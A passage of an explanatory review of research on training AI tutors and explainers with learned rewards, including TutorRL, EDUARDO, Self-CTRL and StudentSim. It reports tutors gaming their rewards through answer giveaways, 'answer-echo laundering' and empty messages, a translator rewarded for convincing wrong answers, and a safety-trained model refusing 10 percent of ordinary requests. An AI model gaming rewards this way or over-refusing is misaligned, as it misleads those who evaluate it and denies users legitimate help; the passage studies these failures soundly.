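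Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They train the solver only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right and the combined system got 56.9 percent. A single model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3 percent, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that it might have done better if it could reason before writing its proof.

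They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They also call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which is a weaker requirement than describing how the solver got there.

The translator's reward may also encourage convincing translations of wrong answers. The translator writes four translations of each solution, and when the answer is wrong, the formula subtracts reward from any translation that scores above the average of the four. But a translation at or below the average loses 2 points, and with only four translations, the penalty for scoring above it is always less than 2 points. A translation slightly more convincing than average therefore always earns more than one at or below the average, even when the answer is wrong.

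Both methods need problems with known answers for training. Kirchner's contractors were also acting as overseers, so the results don't show whether anyone learned from the solutions. A proof that spells out every small step may be quick to check without teaching a reader how to find the next one. The contractors did not see two-sided explanations like those in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

### Prediction of the model's behaviour

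Simulatability can also serve as a reward. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, a small language model, to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a certain kind of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. Separately, they gave it requests of that kind. Before training, the model might claim that it refuses to write anything discriminatory but then write an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

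A panel of language-model judges scored whether the response fitted the description, and the score became the reward. The researchers could use it to change the descriptions, the responses or both. To test the descriptions, they had another model, Gemini, predict whether Llama would refuse new requests, with and without the description. With $A$ for the share of correct predictions, they calculated

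$$\text{simulatability gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Training the descriptions raised this gain from −0.09 to 0.81. If Gemini were right 60 percent of the time without a description, it would be right 56 percent of the time with the original descriptions and 92 percent with the trained ones. In a second test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its own description. Llama refused 36 percent of them before training and 92 percent after.

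Changing the responses instead made the model safer but did not make its descriptions more informative. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, down from 15 percent, but the simulatability gain was −0.29. The model also refused 10 percent of ordinary requests, up from 1 percent.

In early attempts, the model often described its rule as "be safe" in every situation, an empty explanation because it fits almost any response. To discourage this, the researchers asked for descriptions with specific conditions and told the judges to follow different ethical outlooks, so that they would disagree about vague wording. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses. A second model refused so few requests that precise rules had no advantage over vague ones.

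No person made any of the predictions. Gemini may interpret phrases such as "harmful stereotypes" much as Llama does, but a user may interpret them differently. A description can also predict refusals without explaining what causes them.

### Success on the problem the tutor explained

The most direct reward for teaching is how well a student does afterwards. Training involves many thousands of conversations, so researchers simulate the student, usually with a smaller language model.

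Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor called TutorRL in this way. The tutor discussed a mathematics problem with a small model, which then tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in view. The reward was

$$r = s - \lambda\,b$$

where $s$ is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, $b$ is 1 if a judge model found that the tutor gave away the answer or was otherwise unhelpful and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

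Suppose a student always succeeds when the tutor states the answer ($s$ = 1) and succeeds 60 percent of the time after good hints ($s$ = 0.6). Without a penalty, the tutor earns 1 for stating the answer and 0.6 for giving hints. A penalty of 0.3 for stating the answer reduces that reward to 0.7, which is still higher than the reward for hints. A penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.5, so hints earn more, but a different problem or student could require a different penalty.

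| Penalty (λ) | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Raising the penalty mostly reduced giveaways, though not every increase did. With little or no penalty, the tutor also gave away solutions in pieces, leaving the student with questions like "2+3=?".

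The simulated student's success rate may be a poor guide to how well a tutor works with people. In the UK trial, LearnLM did at least as well as human tutors when teachers supervised it, but it raised the simulated student's success rate by only 1.5 or 4.3 points, depending on the version. An ordinary small model not trained as a tutor raised it by 11.3 points, so a developer who relied on the simulated score would have rejected LearnLM. The comparison is loose because teachers supervised LearnLM in the trial, which may also have used a different version.

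### Success on a new problem without the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that stating the answer would no longer raise the student's score. Their training method, EDUARDO, works as follows:

1. Gemini rewrites each mathematics problem with new numbers or a new story. The solution method stays the same, but the answer changes.
2. The student simulator, a frozen copy of Llama 3.1, tries the new version 16 times without help. "Frozen" means that training never changes it.
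3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor doesn't receive the answer and has to work it out.
4. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)". The student's own messages remain.
5. The student tries the new version 16 more times, with only this partly hidden conversation to refer to.
6. A judge model checks two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor said must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as handing it over.

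The program then calculates the normalized gain, which Soós and colleagues also used in their study of news articles. With $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ for the shares of correct attempts before and after the conversation,

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

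If the tutor meets both conditions, the reward is Δ, with positive gains discounted when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run long. If it fails either, the reward is −0.2 regardless of the gain.

In one of the paper's problems, *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0, and the task is to find *m*² − 2*m* + 1. The equation implies that *m*² − 2*m* is 7, so the answer is 8, and there is no need to solve for *m*. In the new version, *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0, and the student must find *r*² − 5*r* + 10, which is 14. Without help, the student got this right in 6 of 16 attempts.

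Suppose that after the conversation it gets 11 of 16 right, or 0.6875. The gain is then

$$\Delta = \frac{0.6875 - 0.375}{1 - 0.375} = \frac{0.3125}{0.625} = 0.5$$

A tutor that passed both conditions and kept its messages short would earn 0.5. If each message were twice the length allowance, the discount would halve this to 0.25. A tutor that named the trick at the start would earn −0.2. One that passed both conditions but confused the student, so that only 4 of 16 attempts were correct, would earn 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125.

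### Why tutors still gave away solutions

Macina and colleagues also trained versions of a small tutor with one part of the method missing.

| Training | Gain on new problems | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two pass-or-fail conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Student retested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

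(The last row is unreliable, because many of that tutor's messages were empty and many of its conversations were cut short.)

A tutor trained without the conditions still stated the solution in 61 percent of conversations. Doing so made no difference to its reward, because the simulated student gained about the same whether it worked out the reasoning or copied it. Language models start with a strong habit of answering questions. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different conversations, so it can't discourage a habit that doesn't affect the reward. The −0.2 penalty for stating the solution roughly halved how often the tutor did so.

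Hiding the tutor's words also left a loophole, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering". The tutor tells the student the answer and asks the student to repeat it, so the answer still appears in the student's own messages. During development, some tutors also sent messages with no content and earned reward for progress the student made alone. The researchers read conversations to find such tricks, and they added a rule against asking students to repeat what the tutor had just said.

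These results give no evidence that withholding solutions helps learning, since all the tutors produced about the same gain. The reasons for withholding them come from research on people, such as the experiments on self-explanation and the Turkish classroom trial. The researchers built a preference for withholding solutions into the conditions. They trained each version only once and at a single model size, so some differences in the table could be due to chance.

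The largest EDUARDO tutor gave away solutions in 9 percent of conversations, the same as before training, but its style changed considerably. In a separate set of simulated lessons, explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent of its teaching moves, as expected from the ban on handing over solutions. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent, although training did not explicitly reward them. The simulated student does better on the new problem when its own messages contain reusable reasoning, and asking for reasons produces more of this reasoning.

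The reward also leaves out some possible benefits of tutoring. The tutor stopped asking students to work independently, which takes longer than one conversation to help. Encouragement remained rare, at 2 percent of moves, because it has no effect on a language model's score, though real students seemed to benefit from it in the ASSISTments trial of live feedback.

The test also doesn't measure what a student remembers. The simulator's own messages stay available to it, like notes a student can use in an exam, and nothing it learns carries over after the conversation. Tutors that gave away the solution in 83 to 93 percent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, so part of the gain may come from practising on a similar problem. Macina and colleagues therefore treat the simulated gain as a weak way to rank tutors and rely more on outside benchmarks. On one of these, which uses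 only a scoring model's ratings, the largest tutor's next message scored higher than a human teacher's 89 percent of the time.

### Making simulated students more realistic

A tutor trained with an unrealistic student may learn to correct mistakes that people don't make. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built simulators from records of real chess players, learners of English and mathematics pupils. They first trained a model on the records of many people in one subject, then adapted a copy to each individual. They tested 60 of these simulators using two scores:

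- Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulator's responses match the student's own, including mistakes. In chess, it is the share of positions in which the simulator plays the move that the person actually played.
- Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator changes a wrong response to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
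|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

For the comparison, the researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to play the student. StudentSim did better on every measure, with the largest advantage in chess.

Higher fidelity makes a simulator more realistic, but higher responsiveness may not. The responsiveness score counts how often the simulator reaches the correct response, not how often the real student did after the same guidance. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so the student never saw it. A simulator that always responded correctly right after guidance would get a perfect score, but many students in the UK trial were still wrong after a hint. A tutor trained with an overly responsive simulator gets too little practice with students who are still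 confused after one explanation.

Yang and colleagues also used a simulated chess player to train a tutor. The tutor explained what was wrong with a real player's bad move, the simulated player chose another move in the same position, and a chess program measured the improvement. Competitive players then rated the explanations without knowing which tutor had written them.

| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalization (1 to 5) |
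|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim scored higher on all three ratings, but the realism of the simulated player may not be the reason. The tutor's reward also depended on whether the explanation described the board correctly and followed the intended teaching style, and the GPT-5.4 version had neither check. The largest improvements were in accuracy and personalization, which are close to what the checks measured. The advantage over the GPT-5.4 version in guidance was only about a quarter of a point, based on 74 sets of ratings by eight people. A fairer comparison would add equivalent checks to the GPT-5.4 reward.

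The ratings also don't show whether anyone's chess improved. The simulated player could see the explanation while choosing its new move in the same position, so an explanation could earn a high reward by naming the best move, as it could with TutorRL. The check on teaching style may have discouraged this.

### What happened with real students

None of these tutor-training studies tested human learners. The nearest evidence comes from *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a smaller part of a tutoring system. A language model wrote the tutor's messages, and a second program learned which of 20 sets of teaching instructions to give that model for each subject and topic. Its reward was a language model's score for 14 features of the conversation, such as whether the student seemed to understand.

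With simulated students, the program's choices scored an average of 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's usual instructions, a highly significant difference. The researchers then randomly assigned 359 Dutch high-school students to a tutor that used either the program or the usual instructions. Over 656 conversations, the average scores were 0.565 with the program and 0.569 without it.

Students went on to do practice exercises after 19.1 percent of conversations when the program chose what it predicted would work best, and after 19.6 percent with the usual instructions. When the program varied its choices to collect more data, the figure was 28.1 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. With the program, longer conversations ended about three turns earlier, which could mean that students understood sooner or gave up sooner.

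The trial was an imperfect test of whether the simulated gain carries over to people, because the program used with real students had only an eighth as much simulated training as the one in the simulated comparison and kept learning during the trial. Its reward was also based on a rating of the conversation rather than a test of the student, so the trial doesn't show how a tutor trained with EDUARDO's reward would do. But it shows that a clear advantage with simulated students can disappear with real ones, even on the same kind of score.
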